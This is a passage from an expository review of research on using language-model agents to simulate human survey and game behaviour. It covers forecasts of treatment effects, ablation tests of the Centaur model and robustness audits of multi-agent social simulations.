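| None | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Levels of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | worse than none | worse than none |
| Always pick a certain number | 0 | worse than none | worse than none |

The fixed numbers matched the original game perfectly and would have ranked first in any comparison based on that game alone, but they failed on the variants. The historical figures also failed on the variants, although their mixture, which was 89% Julius Caesar, had already fitted the original game poorly.

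Manning and Horton next invented four games with smaller ranges of numbers and had the agents play them before collecting any human data. They then recruited 955 people online to play. The chosen mixture of agents had 53–73% less prediction error than GPT-4o without instructions. In some games it also predicted the new players' choices better than the students' results did, so the agents had done more than reproduce the data used to choose them.

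In the final, much larger test, Manning and Horton combined different ranges, bonuses and payment rules to define 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions did. The ratio was 1.38 relative to game-theoretic equilibrium and 1.48 relative to an established model of limited reasoning.

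Random sampling allows a conclusion about all 883,320 games, which a few hand-picked examples could not support. It also limits the effect of contamination, because any games that resemble published ones will make up about the same share of the sample as of the full set.

The conclusion still applies only to that family of games. Arad and Rubinstein had designed the original game to reveal levels of reasoning, so Manning and Horton knew in advance which theory to put in the instructions. Someone predicting reactions to a new tax would have to guess which theory to use. GPT-4o without instructions was also a weak baseline, because it gave nearly the same answer every time in the original game and its variants. Manning and Horton both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that offers software for such simulations.

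### Predicting treatment effects

People who commission simulations often want to know the treatment effect of a message or a policy. A simulation can predict the effect of a message by showing it to some agents and not to others. The best-known test of such predictions is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects, and had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of an experiment.

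GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In studies that were unpublished, and so could not be in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. Memorised results therefore cannot explain the success. The unpublished studies may have been easier to predict, so the higher correlation does not show that GPT-4 does better on new studies.

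Predictive accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of model. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well two models could forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, GPT-3.5's at 0.07, and those of 119 human experts at 0.87.

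Simulations do worse on interactions than on main effects. Yeykelis and colleagues reproduced only 27% of interactions with Claude 3.5. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues ran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions. Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

Field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, have received less attention. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the most common outcome occurred. If 70% of the experiments had found a benefit, a system that always predicted a benefit would have been 70% accurate. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that accuracy was lower in studies of gender and in non-Western settings. For experiments that were already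 published, the model may also have learned some of the results in training.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to groups in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They rebuilt three foreign-policy experiments from 2022, in which people decided alone, as a group of equals, or as a leader with advisers. The experiments varied whether a policy's outcomes appeared as gains or losses, how many people died in an ambiguous military incident, or which side had made a proposal. GPT-4o agents received personal profiles, discussed the case in rounds and then recorded their decisions privately.

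Across the two group settings, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. Guessing at random would do at least that well 11% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues also required agreement on statistical significance, four of the six matched. The human study appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so that data may have included the study.

Zhu and colleagues also examined whether personal traits changed the size of the effects when people decided alone. Human and simulated results agreed in 91 of 108 cases, or 84%. This figure overstates how well the simulation performed, because in all 91 cases neither the people nor the simulation showed a significant difference. People showed a significant difference in six other cases, and the simulation reproduced none of them.

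### Why a high correlation can hide wrong effect sizes

*Nature* published a version of Hewitt's study in 2026, with Ashokkumar as lead author. In a commentary on it, the economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation between predicted and real effects does not reflect this overestimate, because it stays the same when all the predictions double.

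Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 8. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, but they are off by 1, 2 and 4 points, as much as if the simulation had predicted no effect for any message.

With an imperfect correlation, doubling is worse than that. Let σ be the typical size of the real effects, *k*σ the typical size of the predicted ones and *r* the correlation between them. If both sets of effects average about zero, the mean squared error is

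$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2\,(1 + k^2 - 2rk).$$

Predicting zero every time gives an error of σ², and a simulation does better only if *k* is less than 2*r*. With a correlation of 0.85, *k* must be below 1.7. At *k* = 2 the error is 1.6σ², which is 60% higher than the error from predicting zero.

A simulation like this can still rank messages well, and sometimes a simple correction is enough. Multiplying every prediction by *r*/*k*, here 0.425, would reduce the error to (1 − *r*²)σ², or 0.28σ². But the multiplier has to be estimated from experiments with known results, and it helps with a new experiment only if the simulation exaggerates by a similar factor there.

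Matching people's answers does not guarantee matching treatment effects either. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a trial of 11 climate messages and exercises. They used three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The simulated answers were off by 24–26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the predictions of two simple regressions. The estimated effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human data, but the comparison still shows that the error in a model's answers is a poor guide to the error in its estimated effects.

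Li and Ji then tried several prompts for simulating people who had received no message and kept the one whose answers came closest to the real ones, as a careful researcher might before a trial. But data from untreated people cannot show how a model responds to the treatment. The chosen prompt, which included examples of answers from similar people, improved the match to individual answers in all three models but made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude, the error in the estimated effect on climate-friendly action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

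Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, found the same split in two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They set aside 60% of each trial for testing. In the Swedish test data, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four open models, fine-tuned on related trials and surveys, predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

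Next they fine-tuned the models on a pilot sample consisting of one fifth of the trial's data. More than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates now fell within the range of sampling error, but the predicted treatment effects followed the pilot's estimates. In Sweden, the estimated effect of the payment in the pilot was 1.6 points, and models trained on the pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across all five Swedish treatments, these models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of no effect.

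The trials were too small to prove that the models had learned nothing about the treatments, since sampling noise alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points. For the same reason, a good match in a trial this small would not prove that the models had learned something.

The study also shows how hard contamination is to detect. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, which matches the trial's published estimate rather than the 4.7 points in the test data. GPT-4o may have memorised the published figure, but a half-point difference is far too small to be sure. OLMo 2's public training data include the Swedish trial, yet the model failed to reproduce the results, so a wrong prediction does not rule out contamination.

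### Forecasting results published after training

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from current models. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave such plans to language models without internet access, asked them to forecast the effects, and compared the forecasts with results that first became public after each model's stated training cutoff.

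Findings can become public through talks, abstracts or news reports long before a paper appears, so besides checking dates, Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded any paper that had one. When asked, the models reported recalling results from some of the excluded papers but from none of the remaining ones. Finally, Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those whose results a model had forecast best and might therefore have memorised. The models still beat a simple benchmark on the rest.

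The table gives the mean squared error for 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from predicting no effect. Even a perfect forecast would show some error, because the published results contain sampling noise. After adjusting for this noise where the papers made it possible, Astra's error was 62% lower. Half of its forecasts were within about 0.05 standard deviations of the result.

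The forecast effect sizes were also much more accurate than GPT-4's in the earlier study. When Astra forecast that one effect would be larger than another, the real difference was on average 86% of the forecast difference, so Astra exaggerated only slightly. Astra and most of the other models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Each model gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For all but GPT-5.1, the ranges contained the result in 75–83% of cases, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

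These results call for caution because the 862 effects come from only 21 papers, and a few papers account for much of the error. Across the whole study, Vivalt could use only 1,459 of the initial 14,103 forecasting questions, mostly because the rest had no clear counterpart in the published results. The experiments also had unusually detailed plans, and models tended to do better when the plan was longer, so they would probably do worse with a company's one-paragraph idea for an advertisement.

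Vivalt's models also forecast a number directly from a study plan, as an expert would, rather than simulating people. Post-trained models may be better suited to this than to acting like a person, which would explain how newer models can forecast experiments well while their individual choices become less human. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reacted too little to new information when Shao and colleagues had it answer as individual respondents. A researcher who wants only the average effect should therefore also ask the model for a direct forecast, and use experiments with known results to check whether the simulated agents add anything to it.

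## Experiments that remove or scramble parts of the prompt

A model can predict people's choices well without using information about the task they faced. In one experiment in Psych-101, the dataset used to fine-tune Centaur, people see trees that differ in leafiness and branchiness. They press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it, and use the points they earn to learn which trees suit each of two gardens. Someone who has rejected the last six trees may well reject the seventh, so a model could predict choices fairly well from the person's earlier key presses alone. This would not help it predict how people respond to a new kind of tree, or simulate a person who has not pressed anything yet.

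Researchers test what a model relies on by removing part of its prompt and measuring how much worse its predictions become. This method, called *ablation*, needs no new human data because only the prompt changes. The best-documented case is a dispute about Centaur, a model that predicts each choice from a transcript of what the person has seen and done so far.

### Predicting from earlier choices alone

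Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task and kept the choices in some experiments, and did the reverse in others. In one task, people choose repeatedly among 30 options, and nearby options tend to give similar rewards. The stripped prompt left out the task's purpose, the rewards and all feedback, and kept only the possible answers, a marker for each new block and the person's choices. In another task, people make judgments on a nine-point scale from several cues, and removing the cues leaves little more than a string of numbers.

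Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models psychologists had built for these tasks. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from regularities in the sequence of choices.

They tested the reverse on a task where people choose between options described by several attributes. The prompt contained the whole task but presented each decision separately, without the person's earlier choices. Without that history, Centaur did worse than the specialised models.

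This second result matters more for simulation, because a new simulated agent has no history. It is not conclusive, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on whole sessions, where every choice except the first was shown with the earlier ones. Later replies to Xie and Zhu focus on the first result and do not answer this one.

### Removing or replacing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks under three conditions. In one, they deleted the instructions but kept the transcript of trials. In another, they deleted everything except the choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the prompt contained. A model that followed this order would predict J on every trial and so match people's choices poorly.

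Centaur still beat the specialised model in all four tasks without instructions, and even when told to output J. Given only the choices, it beat the specialised model in two of the four. Centaur predicted significantly better with the full prompt than with any of the altered ones. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

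The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion, because deleting the instructions removes little information when the transcript reveals the task. In the gardening experiment, the transcript gives each tree's features, the key the person pressed, the points earned and sometimes the points the other key would have earned. A human reader could probably work out the rules after a few trials.

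The order to output J is a poor test of understanding for a different reason. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people do, and the transcript below the order shows a person pressing other keys too. A good predictive model would infer that this person is ignoring the order. A better test would use an instruction that changes people's behaviour, such as a rule that rejected trees earn points, and compare the model's choices with those of people given the same instruction.

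Beating the specialised models is also an easy test here, because Liu and Ding chose the four tasks where Centaur had the largest lead over those models. Centaur could lose a lot of accuracy and still be ahead. Oh and Gobet later ran Centaur on the same tasks with similar changes. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods from their runs, where lower is better, beside the published scores of the specialised models.

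| Task | Blind guessing | Specialised model | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instructions | Centaur, choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 30 options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
| Judging from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Learning several tasks at once | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

In the gardening task, the specialised model does worse than blind guessing. Centaur also beats it when given only the choices, but Centaur's score of 0.69 is no better than a coin toss, so this result isn't evidence of a shortcut.

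The first and last tasks are better evidence for Xie and Zhu. With only the earlier choices in the prompt, Centaur predicts much better than guessing and better than the specialised model. But in both tasks, its advantage over guessing is only about half what it was with the full prompt. Whether the choices are "enough" therefore depends on whether Centaur is compared with the specialised model or with its own full-prompt score.

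### Four channels of information

Oh and Gobet replied to both critiques in 2026 with a larger set of tests. They divide the prompt into four channels: the instructions, the stimuli that a person sees on each trial, the feedback and the person's earlier choices. With the full prompt, the model predicts the next choice from all four, including the stimuli of the current trial. Under the strongest form of the shortcut hypothesis, the model could predict just as well from the earlier choices alone. Under a weaker form, it also uses the layout of the transcript, but not the information about the stimuli or the feedback.

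To separate these possibilities, they removed information in steps. They first deleted the instructions, then replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with vague phrases, so that a tree with particular features became "a tree" and a payoff became "some points". The layout of each trial stayed the same, and one line listed the permitted answers. Finally, they deleted the trials too, leaving only that line and the choices.

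They measured the effect of each step by *retention*, the share of the model's advantage over blind guessing that survives:

$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{after removal}}}{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here *k* is the number of possible answers, ln *k* is the score for blind guessing, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. A retention of 1 means the removal did not worsen the model's predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing.

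The task with several cues has nine possible answers, so blind guessing scores ln 9 = 2.20. Centaur scores 1.14 with the full prompt, an advantage of 1.06 over guessing. Without the instructions it scores 1.19, so retention is (2.20 − 1.19)/1.06 = 0.95. With only the choices it scores 1.94, so retention is (2.20 − 1.94)/1.06 = 0.25.

Oh and Gobet calculated retention for 27 experiments and their eight main models, all much smaller than Centaur. Average retention was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the stimuli and feedback masked, and −0.26 with only the choices. The order was the same for all eight models. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the choices nor the layout is enough, and that the models mostly use what participants saw and were told.

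They also report that masking accounts for 75.7% of the loss. This is a share of the total fall from 1 to −0.26. That fall is larger than everything the models had learned, so the figure does not mean that they kept a quarter of what they had learned.

### Why average retention fell below zero

A model that merely lacked information could get a retention of zero by guessing, so the negative averages must come from predictions that were confidently wrong.

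Oh and Gobet also published Centaur's own score under every condition. The averages and medians below come from those scores, rounded to one decimal place.

| Condition | Eight smaller models, average | Centaur, average | Centaur, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Choices only | −0.26 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Centaur's averages are close to those of the smaller models, so model size does not explain the result. But the medians are much higher than the averages. In a typical experiment, Centaur kept about half of its advantage after masking and about a quarter when the prompt contained only the choices. Five of the 27 experiments pull the averages below zero, and without them Centaur's averages would be about 0.5 and 0.4.

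At least two of the five probably have such low retention because of the way Oh and Gobet measured it. In these experiments, people travel to a planet by choosing one of two spaceships. There are four spaceships in all, and the full prompt names the two on offer each day. The masked prompt mentions spaceships without saying which two are on offer. Guessing blindly among four scores ln 4 = 1.39, and in one of the experiments Centaur did better than that after masking, with 1.18. But the retention formula used the score for guessing between two options, 0.69, and gave a retention of −2.3.

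The lowest value may have the same cause. In a learning task with two options per trial, Centaur scored 2.07 after masking, almost the same as the score for guessing among eight options (2.08). Oh and Gobet treat part of that task's result as an artefact of the formula, which divides by the models' initial advantage over guessing. That advantage was small, so small changes in score produced large changes in retention.

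Masking can also worsen predictions simply because the prompt looks strange. In the Iowa gambling task, people draw from four decks of cards with different wins and losses. When Oh and Gobet deleted only the instructions, retention fell to 0.63. When they also masked the wins and losses, retention rose to 0.87, and all nine models they tested, including Centaur, did better. Removing information can improve a prediction only if the model was misusing that information. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models treated the transcript as a different task when it had no instructions, or treated a phrase like "some points" as a real payoff.

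Stripping a prompt therefore impairs a model's predictions both by removing information and by making the prompt unlike those the model was trained on. Retention does not separate these effects. One way to separate them would be to fine-tune a second model on prompts that contain only the choices, so that it is tested on the format it was trained on. If that model predicted people much better than Centaur does from the same prompts, the choices would contain information that Centaur fails to use when the rest of the prompt is missing.

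Blind guessing is also a weak baseline. Suppose someone in a card game turns over another card on 90% of trials and stops on the other 10%. A model that gives "turn over" a probability of 90% every time scores 0.33, better than the 0.69 for guessing, although it uses no information about the cards. Some of the performance that remains when the prompt contains only past choices may come from simple habits like this. Researchers can check by adding a model that predicts each person's next answer from how often they have given each answer so far.

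Despite these problems, the strongest shortcut hypothesis is clearly wrong. When Centaur saw only the choices, it kept at most about 87% of its advantage in any of the 27 experiments, and less than half in most. But Xie and Zhu's more modest claim, that much of the advantage comes from the sequence of choices, holds in about a third of the experiments, where Centaur kept more than half of its advantage.

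The two sides agree that deleting the instructions usually does little harm. The main exception is a task where people navigate a subway network, in which the instructions list the letter for each direction of movement. Without them, Centaur's retention fell to 0.33. This supports the idea that the transcript normally makes the instructions redundant.

That result does not carry over easily to surveys or one-off games. The dictator game has no earlier trials from which a model could infer the rules, so the instructions contain nearly all the information. If a researcher changes a rule only in the instructions, and the transcript below them still follows the old rule, Centaur may well follow the old rule too.

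A model can also use the task without using it the way people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of a two-step task, a standard test of learning and planning. Without training on the task, these models matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore argue that a good match is not evidence of human-like mental processes. Oh and Gobet agree that predicting choices does not explain them.

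### Scrambling the order of trials

Oh and Gobet also tested whether their models respond to the order of earlier trials only when they should. For each prediction, they shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the model's probabilities varied.

In the first task, 768 people saw sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent and there was no feedback, so shuffling the earlier trials should not change the predictions. The fine-tuned models' predictions barely changed, as expected, but a model that ignored the earlier trials would produce the same result. To rule this out, a researcher could replace the earlier trials with another person's and see whether the predictions change.

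In the second task, 1,295 people chose between sums of money to be received at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Oh and Gobet expected order to matter here because shuffling produces sequences that the experiment could not have generated, and shuffling did change the models' predictions.

It is less clear that they should have. Suppose a person chooses $100 today over $110 in a year, but chooses $150 in a year over $100 today. Whichever question came first, the smallest sum this person would wait a year for is between $110 and $150. If preferences are stable, the offers and answers contain everything relevant, and a good model would make the same prediction for $130 in either order. Order matters if people's preferences drift or if they compare each offer with the last one. It can also affect a model that has learned the experimenter's procedure for choosing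 offers, or one for which the shuffled sequence is unusual. The test does not distinguish these explanations.

The results are weak evidence about Psych-101 as a whole because they cover only one task of each kind. Oh and Gobet could not easily add more tasks of the first kind, since in most Psych-101 experiments each trial depends on earlier ones.

### Adding a removal test to a stress grid

A removal test can show whether simulated agents use the information that is supposed to make them differ. The difficulties with Centaur suggest replacing that information with something equally ordinary instead of deleting it. In a silicon sample, a researcher can give each agent the personal description of another, randomly chosen respondent. Each prompt still looks normal and offers the same answer options, but the description no longer belongs to the person whose answer the agent must predict.

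Suppose 200 real people answered the question about a 3% limit on rent increases. Half were tenants, 75% of whom said yes, and half were landlords, 50% of whom said yes. The table gives the expected negative log-likelihood for two simulations. One assigns each group the correct probability of saying yes, while the other ignores the descriptions and assigns everyone a probability of 62.5%.

| Simulation | Correct descriptions | Swapped descriptions |
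|---|---|---|
| Uses the description | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Ignores the description | 0.66 | 0.66 |

With the correct descriptions, the two simulations' scores differ by only 0.03, so the simulations might seem equally good. Swapping the descriptions makes the first one clearly worse and leaves the second unchanged. The average answer stays at 62.5% for both simulations before and after the swap, so the researcher has to score each agent against the individual it stands for to detect this difference.

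With 200 people, the expected rise of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.03. Repeating the swap with several random pairings makes the estimate more precise without requiring more human data. The first simulation's score of 0.70 is slightly worse than a coin toss, although that simulation has the correct probabilities for both groups. A score below chance after a swap can therefore mean that the agents rely on the description, and is not a sign that they lack relevant information.

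In an experiment with repeated choices, a researcher can instead swap histories between people, keeping each person's stimuli, choices and feedback together. If the model's predictions hardly change, it is not using the information about the individual in the history.

In a stress grid, the swap adds one cell for each combination of model and condition that the researcher tests. She should run it at least once in the least familiar condition, because agents may use a description on a well-known question but ignore it on a new one. For each swap she should report the original score, the new score and the number of answers available, because a ratio such as retention can hide a small starting advantage or the wrong baseline.

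## Audits of simulations in which many agents interact

Most of the agents discussed so far answer alone. In a simulated society, one agent's reply becomes part of another agent's prompt, so a quirk in one agent can affect the rest.

### How a small change grows

Suppose two agents play a game for ten rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or to act selfishly, which game theorists call defecting. Each agent copies the other's last move, except that it sometimes defects after the other has cooperated. Let *e* be the probability of such a lapse, and let each agent also defect with probability *e* in the first round. A single defection then passes back and forth between the agents, and new lapses add to it. The probability that an agent cooperates in round *t* is

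$$c_t = (1-e)^t.$$

With *e* at 1%, the agents cooperate in 95% of their choices over the ten rounds. With *e* at 10%, they cooperate in 59%. A prompt change that makes a single lapse nine percentage points more likely lowers cooperation by 36 points over the whole game and by 56 points in the last round. Against a program that always cooperates, the same change would lower cooperation by only nine points, because the program never defects in return.

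Interaction can also shrink the difference in behaviour that two prompts produce. If agents given the two prompts differ only in whether they exploit a partner who never retaliates, that difference disappears when the partner does retaliate.

In a larger simulation, an agent's post appears in its neighbours' feeds, they reply to it, and the exchange enters the agents' memories. Testing single agents cannot show how far an error will spread through these exchanges, so group results need separate tests. These tests require a lot of computation because agents in the same run influence each other, so a run with 100 agents provides only one independent observation of the group's behaviour.

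Even the first step of a simulation can be unreliable. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) checked whether Llama-2 and Llama-3 updated opinions as a mathematical model of opinion change prescribes. In the worst of four settings, rewording the prompt raised the share of answers with the wrong sign from 11.8% to 44.0%. Both language models are now old, and they were compared with a mathematical model, not with people. Ju and colleagues also measured errors one step at a time, so their figures do not show how much the errors would accumulate over a full run.

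### Three descriptions of the same player

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) tested a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the hospital game (3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). The two agents had the same model and the same personal description, and they saw the results of earlier rounds.

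The description was of a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stays competitive. It was written as two sentences of prose, a bullet list or a two-column table, with 30 runs for each format. With GPT-5.2, agents given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

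*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with a fuller analysis and slightly different figures. The table gives the change in cooperation in percentage points, with "ns" for effects that were not statistically significant.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose to bullet list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
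| Persona: prose to table | −1.2 (ns) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Rules: neutral to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8 (ns) | −9.0 (ns) | +2.2 |
| History: largest effect of format, either direction | 6.2 | 2.7 (ns) | 13.8 (ns) | 1.0 (ns) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the prose, 97% with the table and 23% with the bullet list. The versions differ slightly in wording as well as format. The prose describes a person, while the list contains orders such as "Maximize your long-term payoff". But the table contains almost the same phrases as the list, so wording cannot explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently with those two. Wording might explain Gemini's results, because the list and the table lowered its cooperation equally.

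The software could also have contributed to the gap. It recorded a defection when it could not parse an agent's reply after one retry, so a format that produced more unparseable replies would make agents look less cooperative. Reporting the share of these replies for each format would show whether this matters.

The changes to the rules altered more than the wording. The moral version described defection as exploitation, which might affect people too. A third version called cooperation the safer choice, although a cooperator can end up with 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1.

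The history of earlier rounds appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Changing the format had small effects on three of the models. The effect on Gemini was 13.8 points, which was not significant but was too large to count as evidence that the format is harmless. All these tests used the prose persona, so they do not show whether the format would matter more with the bullet-list persona.

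The results also contain an unexplained difference in cooperation of at least 17 points. When the team compared personas, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the prose persona. When the team compared versions of the rules with the same persona, moral wording raised cooperation by 19 points, so cooperation under the neutral wording was at most 81%. Either some other setting differed between the two comparisons, or results vary between batches of runs.

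### From one agent to two

To see what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move. The table shows the average effect of persona format, in percentage points and ignoring direction, when an agent plays these programs and when two agents play each other.

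| Model | Prose or list, against programs | Prose or list, two agents | Prose or table, against programs | Prose or table, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to a table is riskier than switching to a bullet list when the agent plays against programs, but less risky when two agents play each other. A researcher who tested only against programs would therefore rank the two changes wrongly for games between agents.

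Interaction probably does not account for all of these differences. In the May results, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the prose against the program that always cooperates. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so a gap of 2.00 means the agent with the table defected in every round, including the first. But when two agents with the table played each other, they cooperated in 97% of rounds, so they must have cooperated in at least 70% of their first moves.

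Agents choose their first moves before seeing their opponents play, so interaction cannot cause a difference in those moves. The prompts probably described the other player differently in the two settings. To isolate the effect of interaction, a researcher should use identical prompts in both settings and check that first moves match between them before comparing later moves.

### An echo chamber of 100 agents

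The other case study simulates a social network where 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent has a short biography and a fixed opinion on a five-point scale. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents become active. Each one sees up to five recent posts from its direct contacts and then posts, reposts, replies or does nothing. Since opinions never change, the simulation can show who interacts with whom, but not whether debate makes anyone more extreme.

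Ye and colleagues grouped the agents into opponents, supporters and neutrals, and measured the share *H* of replies and reposts that stayed within a group. They also calculated *stance assortativity*, which corrects for chance:

$$r = \frac{H-E}{1-E}.$$

Here *E* is the share of interactions that would stay within a group if agents ignored each other's opinions. A value of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means all interactions stay within groups.

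They first varied *homophily*, the extent to which like-minded agents are connected at the start. In networks with low, medium and high homophily, GPT-5.2 agents produced an assortativity of 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287, and 46%, 54% and 54% of interactions were within groups. They treat the rise past 50% as a shift from mostly cross-group contact to something like an echo chamber. That threshold makes sense for two equal groups, but with three, random mixing could keep well under half of interactions within groups. Assortativity was above zero even in the low-homophily network, so its agents already favoured their own group.

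Next, the team assigned the best-connected positions, or *hubs*, to opponents of regulation, to supporters, to a mixture of both, or at random. Assortativity did not differ significantly across these four arrangements, but the share of interactions that were within groups ranged from 69% with opponents as hubs to 76% with supporters as hubs.

All the networks in the hub test had medium homophily and the same distribution of connections as the medium network in the homophily test. Yet at least 69% of interactions stayed within groups in each hub-test network, compared with 54% in the earlier one. This unexplained gap of at least 15 points is larger than the 8-point effect of homophily. Thirty runs on one network measure its result precisely but do not show how much results vary between networks of the same kind. An audit should therefore use several networks for each condition, just as a paraphrase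 test needs several wordings.

Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277 and the share of interactions within groups from 54.2% to 56.8%. Raising the proportion of active agents from 30% to 50% had no significant effect, and neither did lengthening agents' memory from two rounds to four.

In October, Ye and colleagues reported the same comparisons for GPT-5.2 again, with different results. A longer feed raised assortativity by only 0.001, while more active agents raised it by 0.068. Longer memory again had no significant effect on GPT-5.2, but it raised assortativity in the other three models. Chance could explain the change for feed size, because the two estimates are only about two standard errors apart. The effect of activity is probably too large for the first experiment to have missed by chance, which suggests that something else about the simulation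 had changed. The null results from May are therefore weak evidence that those settings do not matter.

The October experiments also changed the personas in the network from bullet points to prose. This lowered assortativity by 0.194 for GPT-5.2, more than the 0.145 difference between the low- and high-homophily networks in May. It lowered assortativity by 0.035 for Gemini and had no significant effect for Claude or DeepSeek. The bullet points gave each agent's opinion as a number with a key, while the prose put it into words, so the agents may have given opinions more attention in one format than in the other.

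GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action under both formats in 99.7% of cases but interacted with the same agent in only 55.1%. An audit that checked only how often agents post and reply would have found almost no effect. However, 55.1% understates the agreement, because the measure counts a decision as a mismatch when neither version of the agent replied to or reposted anyone. Two runs with identical personas may also diverge, so the figure should be compared with the agreement between such runs.

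### Changes of design and changes of representation

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes of *design*, which alter the simulated system itself, such as the model, the network or the rules for who acts when, from changes of *representation*, which alter only how the prompt presents that system, for example by turning a paragraph into a list. They also ask whether each change corresponds to something that matters for the behaviour under study. Their audit card, which records these judgements, is part of reporting the results.

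Homophily and hubs exist in real social networks. People whose friends share their views see more posts that they agree with, so a simulation of echo chambers should respond to homophily. If it produced equally strong echo chambers in every network, it would be as unresponsive as the agent that says yes to every question about rent. Sensitivity to network structure can therefore be a finding about when echo chambers form. By contrast, the 76-point gap is a fault, because no theory of cooperation predicts that people become selfish when someone describes them in bullet points.

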